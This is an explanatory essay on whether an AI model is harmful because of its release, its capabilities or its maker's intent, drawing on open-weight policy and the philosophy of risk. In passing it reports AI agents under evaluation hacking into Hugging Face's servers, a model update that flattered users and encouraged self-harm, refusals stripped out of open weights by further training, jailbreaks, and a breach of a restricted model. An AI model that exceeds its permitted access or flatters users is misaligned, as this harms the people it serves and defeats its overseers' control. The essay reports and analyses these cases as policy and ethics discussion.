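# Release, capability or intent: what makes an AI model harmful

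## Models, weights and the three claims about harm

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a caption. Current models also write programs, operate computers and search other people's software for security flaws, and some of that work can do serious damage. People who call a model harmful mean different things. Some object that its developer has released it widely, some that it can do dangerous things whoever uses it, and some that its maker built it for a bad purpose. Philosophers of harm and risk and lawmakers both have views on which of these complaints should count, but the answers depend on how developers build and distribute models.

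### What the weights are

To make a model, a developer sets up a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs a huge quantity of examples through it. A training procedure shifts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants, so nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on models with public weights that the values of the weights determine what the model produces from a given input.

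In practice the weights are a file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes up at least 405 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further.

A closed model is one whose file the developer keeps, so everyone else uses it through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone may download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper, and says some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home.

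### From training to download

The powers to run a model, alter it, watch how people use it, and withdraw it change hands as the model leaves the developer's premises. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a useful example because in August 2026 Z.ai deliberately slowed its release.

Training usually starts with a long and costly run that produces a base model. Shorter rounds of further training, called post-training, then shape how the model behaves and sharpen particular skills. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and credited the improvement to post-training. As part of that post-training, Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is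 nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During training the developer holds all four powers and can withdraw the model by deleting a file.

Internal testing doesn't give anyone outside the developer access to a model's capabilities. Z.ai, for example, scored GLM-5.3 at 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws. At this stage, a developer may also use the model on its own projects, which is called internal deployment. Accidents can still happen while the developer keeps the weights private. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

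Z.ai next restricted access, holding the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Under such an arrangement, the developer can still monitor partners and cut them off. NTIA mentions another form of restricted access, giving vetted researchers the weights themselves, which would also let them alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have made their restrictions lasting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Staged release is meant to let problems surface while the developer can still act on them, and two weeks is short for that purpose. The research NTIA cites on staged release describes periods of weeks, months and sometimes years.

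A public service opens the model to anyone with an account. Customers send requests to the model, which runs on machines that the developer or its host controls. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at this stage in the second half of July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) gives 16 July as its release date and 27 July as the latest date planned for releasing the weights. Some developers let customers train a customised version through the service, but the developer decides how far that goes. The developer can also filter requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News points out that the discovery was possible partly because the system is closed. The developer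 can also withdraw a version of the model. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published as open weights and could not have recalled in the same way.

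Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer no longer has sole control over any of the four powers. Anyone can run or alter the model. A company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but nobody can monitor every user. The developer can remove the file from the platform where it first appeared, but copies elsewhere remain. Mistral AI, a French developer, once distributed a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point that anyone could shut down. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

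Not everyone can run a published model on their own hardware, though. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making a model available and making it usable, and they estimated in early 2025 that the processors for running Llama 3.1 405B on-premises would cost at least $200,000. Large models therefore tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take them down have more effect than they would on a laptop. But renting is cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at the developer's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it matched. Users also like open weights for their low cost and independence from any one supplier, and more than 70 companies urged policymakers in a July 2026 letter not to prohibit them.

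### Why safeguards come off

Developers train some safeguards into a model and add others around it. Request filters, monitoring software and account bans are separate from the weights, so they don't apply when someone runs the weights privately.

In post-training, the developer adjusts a model's weights so that it declines certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This changes how the model responds but mostly leaves in place what it learned about the subject from its original training data. Because refusals are patterns in the weights, someone who can change the weights can train the model to stop refusing, with far less data and computing power than the developer used to build it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the job burdensome. Removing refusals is not yet burdensome, and CBS News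 found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual name for versions without refusals.

Cappos calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless", which is about right for refusals and external filters. But a developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less knowledge for anyone to uncover. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another attempt, on gpt-oss, that failed. It is unclear whether this could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

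Users can tamper with closed models too. They get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and some have weakened safeguards through the training services that developers sell. The developer can then patch the model, which it cannot do to a copy on someone else's machine. Safeguards also sometimes block legitimate users. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after the guardrails on American closed models blocked its requests.

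### How far open-weight models trail

The best closed models are still months ahead of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the gap in May 2026 with an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the older model to count as having caught up.

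Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but acknowledges that its data are imperfect.

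AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and about as well on the networks as one from November 2025. This is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten AISI found for most of 2025. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber skills. Two closed models also made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and the lag can't be used to predict when open-weight models will do the same. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it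 appeared, but still significantly weaker than the strongest American closed models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, dated 16 October 2026, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capability. This seems to conflict with Z.ai's own announcement, in which GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on CyberGym. I expect Epoch AI's index to be nearer the truth, because it combines several results and comes from an outsider, whereas Z.ai reported one score for a skill it had specifically trained.

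A model that lags behind the frontier can still be capable of doing damage. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but not yet sent out to users to create working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Three views of the danger

On the release view, a model is dangerous only once its developer has distributed it. By the same reasoning, a poison recipe locked in a chemist's drawer puts people at risk only once someone publishes it.

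The capability view is that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous from the moment it exists. Similarly, people call a tiger in a zoo dangerous even when it is asleep behind bars, and the bars are there because it is dangerous.

According to the purpose view, the maker's purpose should shape how we judge the model itself. A thumbscrew works much like a carpenter's clamp, yet most people would call the thumbscrew vile, even in a museum case where it will never hurt anyone again.

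The three views differ on the two weeks in which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. On the release view, nearly all of the danger came when the model could be downloaded, and giving a few vetted partners access had added only a little. On the capability view, the danger was already there when Z.ai finished training, and the delay was a way of managing it. On the purpose view, we have to look at the training, in which Z.ai set out to make the model good at finding security flaws. The company presented this as help for defenders, which may or may not have been its whole intention, and attackers can use the same skill.

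### Four things to judge

Calling a model "harmful" can also mean that it has caused harm, that it is dangerous, that making or releasing it was wrong, or that its maker deserves blame. These judgments can differ widely, even about the same model.

Suppose a six-person firm trains a model to find faults in the software that controls water pumps. Before publishing the weights so that small waterworks can use the model for free, the firm pays a respected laboratory to find out whether a saboteur could use it to wreck a pumping station. The laboratory makes a mistake that no client could have spotted and wrongly concludes that a saboteur could not. In the first month after release, eleven people download the weights, all of them waterworks engineers, and they use the model to repair some pumps.

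The model has caused no harm so far. It is still dangerous, because being dangerous means tending to cause harm in given circumstances, and here the circumstances include a public file that any saboteur could obtain. Releasing it was wrong, at least in the sense that anyone who knew the facts would have advised against it. Some philosophers tie wrongness to the evidence a person had, and they would judge the release less harshly. The firm deserves little blame, since it asked a competent laboratory the right question and believed the answer.

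If a twelfth person downloads the file and uses it to cut off a town's water, the harm is grave, even though the weights are the same and the firm knew no more when it published them. If instead there is no saboteur, but the laboratory gets its answer right and the firm reads the warning and publishes anyway, the firm deserves a good deal of blame even though the release has hurt nobody.

The release and capability views are both about the model's danger, but they differ on which circumstances count in judging what a model tends to do. Neither settles how much blame a developer deserves. The purpose view judges the model partly by its maker's intent, which ordinarily bears on the maker's blame. Someone who thinks a firm's good intentions have no bearing on the damage its model could do to a pumping station will suspect that this confuses blame with danger. A defender of the view will cite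 the thumbscrew as an object we judge by the purpose it was made for.

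## What it means to call an unused model harmful

Philosophers usually start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had it not happened, and the size of the harm is the difference in how well their life goes. A burglary harms a shopkeeper because she would otherwise still have her stock, even if she was rich before and is rich afterwards.

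The account covers events, and a model is a file, so we apply it to what people do with the model, such as training, publishing or running it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and nobody, inside the company or out, ever runs it. The training may have harmed people. A neighbour of the data centre may have slept badly because of the cooling fans, and a security engineer who read about the model may have worried for weeks. But both would have suffered just as much if the finished file had been gibberish. The model's capabilities have made no difference to anyone's life, so w₁ equals w₀ and the model has harmed nobody. Evaluation counts as use, so this example excludes models like the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face while under evaluation.

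The main rival account also implies that an unused model has harmed no one, because a model that nobody runs has caused nothing. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a version of this causal account, on which an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off. The two accounts give different answers when there is a substitute. Suppose a saboteur uses one model to cut off a town's water, and would otherwise have used another just as effectively. Publishing the first model helped to cause the loss of water, but it left the town no worse off than it would have been. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do, is based on the same comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

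Someone who still wants to call an unused model harmful can argue that being at risk already makes a person worse off, or can use "harmful" to mean dangerous, as people do when they call chemicals in a sealed bottle harmful.

### Whether being at risk is already a harm

Suppose nobody downloads the pump model described earlier, and the firm takes it down after a year. During that year, any saboteur could have downloaded it. A baker in a town with the right kind of pumps never hears about the model, and her water never stops. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), calls a risk like hers a pure risk, meaning that the harm does not occur and the people at risk don't know about the risk.

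Many people think that wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed. Rowe points out that on this principle, far more actions would call for compensation if risks were harms. If the firm has harmed her by putting her at risk, it might owe compensation to every household in the town.

The philosophers in this dispute mostly use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. The relevant interests are what Feinberg called welfare interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever else they want from life.

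Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), argued that people also have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. In her example, someone neglects to repair an aeroplane's engine and flies it anyway. The passengers would rather be in a sound plane, and thwarting that preference lowers their welfare even if the plane lands safely. The risk is objective, in that it depends on how often planes in that condition crash, not on what anyone on board believes. The baker would surely prefer that strangers not have the means to wreck her town's pumps. On Finkelstein's view, the firm thwarted that preference for a year, even though the baker never knew.

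But this preference probably doesn't count in its own right. The baker wants to avoid the risk because she wants running water, and she had running water all year. Someone who carries an umbrella only to stay dry is no worse off for losing it on a day without rain. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry similarly argues that our interest in not being at risk of injury derives from our interest in not being injured, and that only a setback to a core interest is a harm. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a desire-based account much like Finkelstein's, but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

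Risk in Finkelstein's sense is also harder to measure for models than for planes. Estimating a frequency requires records of similar cases, which exist for planes with neglected engines but not for a model that can do something no earlier model could. The baker's town also belongs to many groups, including towns with old pumps, towns with pumps connected to the internet, and towns that someone has wanted to sabotage, and each group has its own frequency.

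Rowe's objection is about timing. He imagines that Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine so that the gun fires if ball 13 comes out. She points the gun at Adam, who is unaware of it, and sets twenty balls tumbling. If the risk harms Adam, it must start harming him at some moment. Rowe rules out the moment when Beth finishes building the machine, because there is no risk until she starts it. He also rules out the moment when a ball comes out, because by then the outcome is settled.

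The remaining question is whether the risk harms Adam while the balls are tumbling. If a perfect predictor said that ball 13 would not come out, a guardian of Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine stopped. Yet if the risk itself were harming Adam, Rowe argues, it would be worth paying to remove it. One could object that real people lack such predictions and have to go by what they believe. But that makes the risk subjective, and Rowe thinks that a belief in Beth's head cannot by itself set back Adam's interests.

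The pump model is a machine of this sort, with the saboteur in the role of ball 13. A guardian who knew that no saboteur would come that year would pay nothing on the baker's behalf to have the file taken down. Rowe's remark about the finished but idle machine also bears on models that a developer has trained but not released, though he seems to reach his conclusion too quickly. If passers-by can reach the start button, Adam is at some risk before anyone presses it. Similarly, thieves may be able to reach a file on a company's server.

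Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe's predictor removes the risk instead of showing it to be harmless. He takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows everything that can be known. If perfect prediction is possible, this reasoner gives ball 13 a probability of zero, so Adam was never at risk and the example doesn't show that risk is harmless. If perfect prediction is impossible, Adam may well be at risk, and his guardian may have a reason to pay. Stefánsson compares risk in this sense to temperature, which can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner knows how hot it is.

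On Stefánsson's view, the firm may have harmed the baker by setting back her interest in safety. That depends on whether anyone could in principle have foreseen that no saboteur would come, which nobody knows. Rowe anticipates this difficulty, arguing that even a successful objective account would struggle to guide action because people usually cannot tell how much objective risk they are imposing.

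John Oberdiek, another philosopher in the dispute, thinks the harm lies in lost options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go that way. This account fits the pump model well. While the model was online, the town's engineers could not connect their pumps to the internet as safely as before, whether or not they knew it. The account fits the baker less well, because she had no decisions to make about pumps.

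Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, thinks that Oberdiek's account misses what is serious about the worst cases. If someone shoots at you and misses, your main complaint is that the shooter treated you as a target and denied your equal moral standing, not that you lost the option of stepping safely to the left. Placani thinks this treatment sets back your interest in dignity, even if you are in a coma and never find out. This is also her answer to Perry, who himself counts dignity among the core interests. She limits her claim to people who deliberately raise the chance of harm in order to bring it about, without the victim's consent. She allows that reckless or negligent risks may set back dignity too, but does not try to work out which ones do.

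The waterworks firm was not aiming at anybody, so Placani's main argument gives the baker no complaint. But on Placani's view, a gang that trained a model to cut off her town's water could harm the baker before it ran the model. Suppose that, unknown to the gang, the training failed and the weights are useless. In a parallel case from Rowe, Beth fires a revolver at Adam, believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, but she has actually loaded a blank. She wrongs Adam, and may well affront his dignity, although there was no chance of her shooting him. Similarly, the gang disrespects the baker whether or not its weights work. Placani requires the attacker to have actually raised the chance of harm, but her appeal to disrespect doesn't explain why that should matter. If the harm comes from the gang's conduct, it isn't a reason to call the model harmful.

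Counting risks as harms also leads to double counting. Suppose two towns each lose their water for a day, the first after facing a 50% risk of losing it and the second after facing a 25% risk. It would be odd to say that the first town suffered more. Placani answers that the harm, when it occurs, includes the risk that led to it, as a plant includes the seed it grew from. This avoids the double counting, but then a risk counts as a separate harm only for people who escape what it threatened.

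Stefánsson's argument gives the strongest support for saying that the pump model harmed the baker, because it applies even if she was unaware and no one acted with malice. But it applies only if she was at risk, so anyone who says the model harmed her must first show that it was dangerous to her.

### Whether the danger is in the weights

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. An unused model can be dangerous in the same way if it would produce a working attack on a water pump when a competent person ran it and asked for one.

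It is less clear whether this disposition belongs to the weights alone. A thing has its intrinsic properties because of the way it is, and its extrinsic properties because of its relations to other things. For example, being made of steel is intrinsic to a key, while being the only key to the cellar is extrinsic. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic ones, so comparing duplicates is a way to tell the two apart. This test suits models unusually well because two copies of a weights file can be exactly identical.

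Most dispositions look intrinsic. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are not, and Park (2017) sets out her case in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* in order to attack it. McKitrick thinks a property is probably a disposition if it has a characteristic manifestation, circumstances that typically bring the manifestation about, a true statement of what would happen in those circumstances, and a name of the form "the disposition to do such-and-such". A key's power to open a certain door meets all these conditions, but if someone changes the lock, the key loses that power without changing itself. McKitrick's other examples include a city that bombers can destroy. If its people build a system outside the city that shoots down every hostile plane, the city is no longer vulnerable, although the city itself has not changed.

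GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser resemble the key. Once users install the security fixes, the same weights can no longer open those doors.

Park replies that a thing can have a disposition even when it can't currently show it. The key would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, and bombs would still destroy the city if someone knocked out its defences. The key opens doors because of its shape and solidity, and changing the lock alters neither. An extrinsic disposition would add nothing to that explanation, so Park sees no reason to believe such dispositions exist.

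Park's argument implies that a model's danger lies entirely in its weights, but it counts too many things as dangerous. If any change to the surroundings is allowed, every key can open every door, because someone could always fit a matching lock. A program that sorts holiday photographs would count as deadly, because it would kill people if a hospital let it control the ventilators. To avoid this, Park would have to say which changes to the surroundings are allowed, and then what a thing is disposed to do would depend partly on its surroundings.

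A key's power to open any lock of a certain shape is intrinsic to the key, but its power to open the cellar door also depends on the door's lock. Similarly, a model's power to write an attack on software with a certain flaw is in its weights, but its power to cut off the baker's water also depends on whether her town's pumps have the flaw and whether anyone who would exploit it can reach the model. The philosopher David Lewis noted in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that two things can each be disposed to respond to the other and produce a result jointly. A break-in is such a result, since it takes both a capable model and a weak system.

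### One model under two names

In September 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Suppose this means the weights are the same, and a request for a working attack on a pump succeeds under one name but not the other.

If danger is intrinsic, Fable and Mythos are equally dangerous, because they share the same weights. On this view, the safeguards are like an antidote to a poison. *Unfinkable dispositions* explains that an antidote interferes with the process by which a poison would kill but leaves intact whatever makes it deadly, so the poison is still poisonous when an antidote is available. Similarly, a thief who copied the weights would get the same thing from behind the stricter safeguards as from behind the looser ones.

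If a model's danger depends on how it is deployed, two equally capable models can differ in how dangerous they are. Most people who would misuse a model have an account but cannot steal the weights, so they can do more damage through the service with looser safeguards.

The comparison is less exact if some of the safeguards are in the weights, as trained refusals are. If Fable and Mythos had different refusals, their weights would differ, and one could be more dangerous than the other even on the intrinsic view. The difference would probably be small, because further training easily removes refusals. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more fundamental safeguard, because it weakens the dangerous capability itself.

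The capability view is stronger if danger is intrinsic to the model, because locks, filters and delays can then contain the danger but not reduce it. In that case, a developer that adds a filter and says its model is now less dangerous is being imprecise.

If danger is extrinsic, the same developer may be right, because access and defences are part of the danger. This supports the release view, since publishing the weights makes the model more dangerous rather than just giving an existing danger more opportunities. But the surroundings can also change in other ways. An unreleased model becomes more dangerous if someone steals it or if its developer connects it to the internet with too little supervision, and a published model becomes less dangerous when people update their software. Whether danger is intrinsic or extrinsic, the maker's purpose for the model doesn't count towards it, unless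 a purpose can be part of an artefact.

Someone who thinks a model's danger depends on its surroundings can still judge models mainly by their capability. Surroundings can change quickly and without warning. Filters fail, employees leave with files, and developers publish weights they had meant to keep. The capability stays in the weights despite these changes, so it may be the best single predictor of the harm a model could do over several years. Developers can also test capability before release, when most of the model's later surroundings don't exist yet. Similarly, people who store explosives sort them by their contents, although the danger on a given day also depends on how they are stored.

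This is a good reason to measure capability, but the prediction is reliable only for models in roughly similar surroundings. A mediocre model with direct control of the town's pumps may be a greater threat to the baker than a much more capable one on a disconnected machine. Capability test results also depend on the surroundings in which the model is tested. Breaking into AISI's undefended simulated networks, for instance, doesn't show that a model could break into a defended network.

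## The argument that danger begins with distribution

Publishing a model's weights changes its surroundings more than almost anything else a developer does. The release view builds on this, and its argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. A model harms people only when someone uses it.
2. Before release, only a few people use the model, and the developer watches them.
3. Release multiplies the users and removes the oversight.
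4. So release creates the danger.

Developers sometimes reason this way. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model's skill at finding security flaws helps defenders but could speed up attacks if the model were broadly available.

### Whether the premises hold

The first premise holds as long as "use" includes a developer's own tests. Even running a model may not be enough to cause harm. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, points out in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a model can write a database command, but the command takes effect only if someone has given the model access to the database. Lack of access offers less protection when the model's output is advice, because a person who asks how to make a poison can carry out the instructions by hand.

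The argument moves from a premise about harm to a conclusion about danger, so it also assumes that a model's danger depends on its surroundings and is not intrinsic to its weights.

How many people use an unreleased model, and how closely they are watched, depends on the developer. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. It held a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before, because it was worried about damage to its own systems. A company's staff is small compared with the public, but they can run as many copies of a model as the hardware allows, so a model with few users may still be used heavily. Monitoring can also fail, as it did when outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, which The Decoder reported in *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos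 AI model*.

The claim that release multiplies users and removes oversight combines two changes that can happen separately. A public service multiplies the users while the developer continues to monitor them. Sending the weights to ten university laboratories adds few users but gives up most of the monitoring. Publishing the weights for download usually does both, but a free chat page may reach more would-be criminals than a model that needs eight expensive processors to run. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have used popular chat interfaces for advice in terrorist attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the risk from the largest open-weight models mainly with well-resourced actors, who can afford the hardware and expertise. These actors are few, but they are also the most able to carry out an attack.

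The loss of oversight is less open to doubt. For example, a company running a closed service can attach watermarks and other labels to its model's output, but according to the same framework, people running downloaded weights can remove them.

Even if all the premises are true, the word "creates" is too strong. A few monitored users can still do harm, so the model was already somewhat dangerous before release. The premises support the claim that release makes a model more dangerous, perhaps by a very large factor, but not the release view's claim that a model is dangerous only once its developer distributes it. Release also brings in users who reduce the danger, such as the engineers who repaired pumps with the waterworks firm's model.

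### Why a few uses may be fine and many disastrous

If publishing a model's weights is bad because people can then run it without supervision, making the model would seem bad too, since its maker can also run it without supervision. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, answers in *If a little is good, is more better* that costs and benefits need not grow at the same rate. Suppose that each use does a similar amount of good but carries a tiny chance of a catastrophe, such as a global pandemic, that cancels all the good. A few uses will probably bring benefits without a catastrophe, while a great many will almost certainly cause one.

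Let p be the chance that one use leads to catastrophe, A the benefit of a safe use, B the loss in a catastrophe and K the number of uses. The chance that all K uses are safe is (1 − p)ᴷ, and in that case the benefits add up to KA. Otherwise the benefits vanish and the loss is B. The expected value is therefore

KA(1 − p)ᴷ − B(1 − (1 − p)ᴷ).

In the discussion under his post, Filan sets p = 0.01, A = 2 and B = 100, and compares one use with a thousand. The two middle rows of the table show the results of his formula for numbers of uses in between.

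| Uses | Chance of no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | +0.98 |
| 50 | 61% | about +21 |
| 125 | 28% | just below 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about −99.9 |

The value peaks near 50 uses because each safe use adds to the benefit that a catastrophe would destroy. After 49 safe uses, a catastrophe would destroy 98 units of benefit and do another 100 units of harm. A 1% chance of losing 198 units is an expected loss of 1.98, which equals the expected gain from a 99% chance of 2 more units on the fiftieth use. After that, the expected loss from each further use exceeds the expected gain. A developer could therefore be right to make a model and use it fifty times, but wrong to let a thousand other people use it once each.

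Filan's numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on his assumption that a catastrophe destroys all the benefits. One reader objected that expected value should grow in proportion to the number of uses, which would be true if a catastrophe left the benefits of other uses intact. Each use would then be worth 0.98, and a thousand uses would be worth 980. Filan's assumption suits a pandemic that kills everyone, but not a saboteur who cuts off one town's water, because the pumps that engineers have repaired elsewhere stay repaired. For ordinary hacking or fraud, his argument gives no reason to think that a model worth using once is not worth using a million times.

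The formula also assumes that uses are independent. Suppose instead that the 1% reflects uncertainty about the model itself. Either it can help to start a pandemic, and will do so the first time anyone runs it, or it can't. A thousand uses then carry no more risk than one, and their expected value is +1,979. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since all users get the same capability but want to do different things with it.

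The assumption that benefits grow linearly matters less. Filan mentions that they might instead grow with the square of the number of uses, as some people think a network's value does. This would put the peak later, but the exponential fall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe would eventually outweigh even that growth.

### Counting uses instead of copies

The formula counts risky uses whether or not the weights are open. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes its closed model Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. One owner running many copies of a private model could also pass 125 uses in a morning. By Filan's numbers, either would be as disastrous as publishing the weights.

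A defender of the release view can reply that closed services reduce p, because filters block some requests and monitoring catches some users in time. But the reduction has to be very large. If safeguards cut the risk per use a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the expected value stays positive until about 73,000 uses. A service with hundreds of millions of customers could easily pass that number in a day.

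Release may also raise p by changing who the users are. One commenter on Filan's post suggested that studying virology under professors selects for talented and dedicated people and surrounds them with colleagues who might notice if something were wrong, whereas people can learn from a model alone and unobserved. Another pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, recruited mostly from top universities. But even a modest difference between users would matter. If the risk is 1% for vetted users and 3% for everyone else, each use by a vetted person is worth +0.98 and each use by anyone else is worth −1.06, even if a catastrophe doesn't affect the other benefits.

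This gives the release view a better answer to the question about making models, because it also applies to lesser harms. Making a model can be acceptable even when publishing it is not, if publication brings in more dangerous users or removes working safeguards. But then the problem is the users and the missing safeguards, which a badly run closed service can also have.

### What it is worth to be able to undo a release

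Publishing weights is also irreversible, which would be a drawback even if the number of users stayed the same. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that there is no "undo button" and that licences are a poor substitute for one. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

Suppose that releasing a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years if it is safe, or 30 units of harm a year over the same period if it is dangerous. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous, and everyone will know after one year. If the developer publishes the weights, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If it instead offers the model through a service that it can shut down after a year if the model proves dangerous, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = +61.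 The model and its users are the same in both cases, so the difference of 81 units is the value of being able to correct a mistake.

That ability does not help if the developer learns nothing after release, or learns that the model is dangerous and leaves it running. It also helps little if a catastrophe happens in the first week.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It had about 90 minutes to do so, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, but Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for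 trusted cyber defenders*).

No government could have withdrawn a downloaded model so quickly, or perhaps at all. But the power to withdraw a model can be misused. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding, because the jailbreak behind it had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find, but its customers still lost access. Irreversibility is one of the attractions of open weights for people who want a model that nobody can take away.

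The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), thinks it is better to wait than to push now for a ban on open weights. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to ban open weights after the first small attack. He also thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up goodwill.

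A ban would stop the next release, but the model that helped with the first attack would stay on people's computers. So waiting is safe only if the models already published by then can't help with a much worse attack. Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody will attempt a small attack before models can help with a catastrophic one.

### The user who chooses to do harm

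Another objection to the release view is that someone has to choose to misuse a published model before it causes harm. If a saboteur downloads the pump model and cuts off a town's water, the saboteur is to blame, not the firm that published the model. In law, an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm is called a *novus actus interveniens*.

This is a weak objection to the claim that release makes a model dangerous. How dangerous something is depends partly on what people are likely to do with it, and free choices can be quite predictable. Leaving a car unlocked with the keys inside makes theft more likely, even though the thief acts freely. The objection is better understood as a claim about who is responsible for the harm.

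The usual reply is that an intervening act doesn't excuse someone who could have foreseen it. The waterworks firm can't tell which of its users will be saboteurs, but suppose that one downloader in 10,000 is. The chance that at least one downloader is a saboteur is then about 0.1% with eleven downloads and more than 99% with 50,000. With 50,000 downloads, the firm can be almost certain that someone will choose sabotage, even though each downloader still chooses freely.

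*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the legal defence that developers might raise when someone jailbreaks a model, or gets around its safeguards. It argues that the defence should apply only to sophisticated jailbreaks and should not be available to developers with weak safeguards. By that standard, the defence would rarely help a developer that publishes a model's weights, because removing the model's refusals is easy.

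A developer may not be to blame for a harm it foresaw if it could do nothing to prevent it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that everyone who contributes to a morally significant outcome should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this to people who make hacking tools, but questions whether they can reasonably foresee the consequences and have enough power to prevent them. A developer of open weights can prevent harm by not publishing them, but can do very little once they are published.

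Buytaert thinks responsibility should follow control. Developers are responsible for testing and release, and the sites that distribute models are responsible for checking the files and where they came from. Companies that build products are responsible for the permissions they give a model, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to the Drupal project, which isn't responsible when someone uses its software to run a fraudulent website but does control how it handles reports of security flaws.

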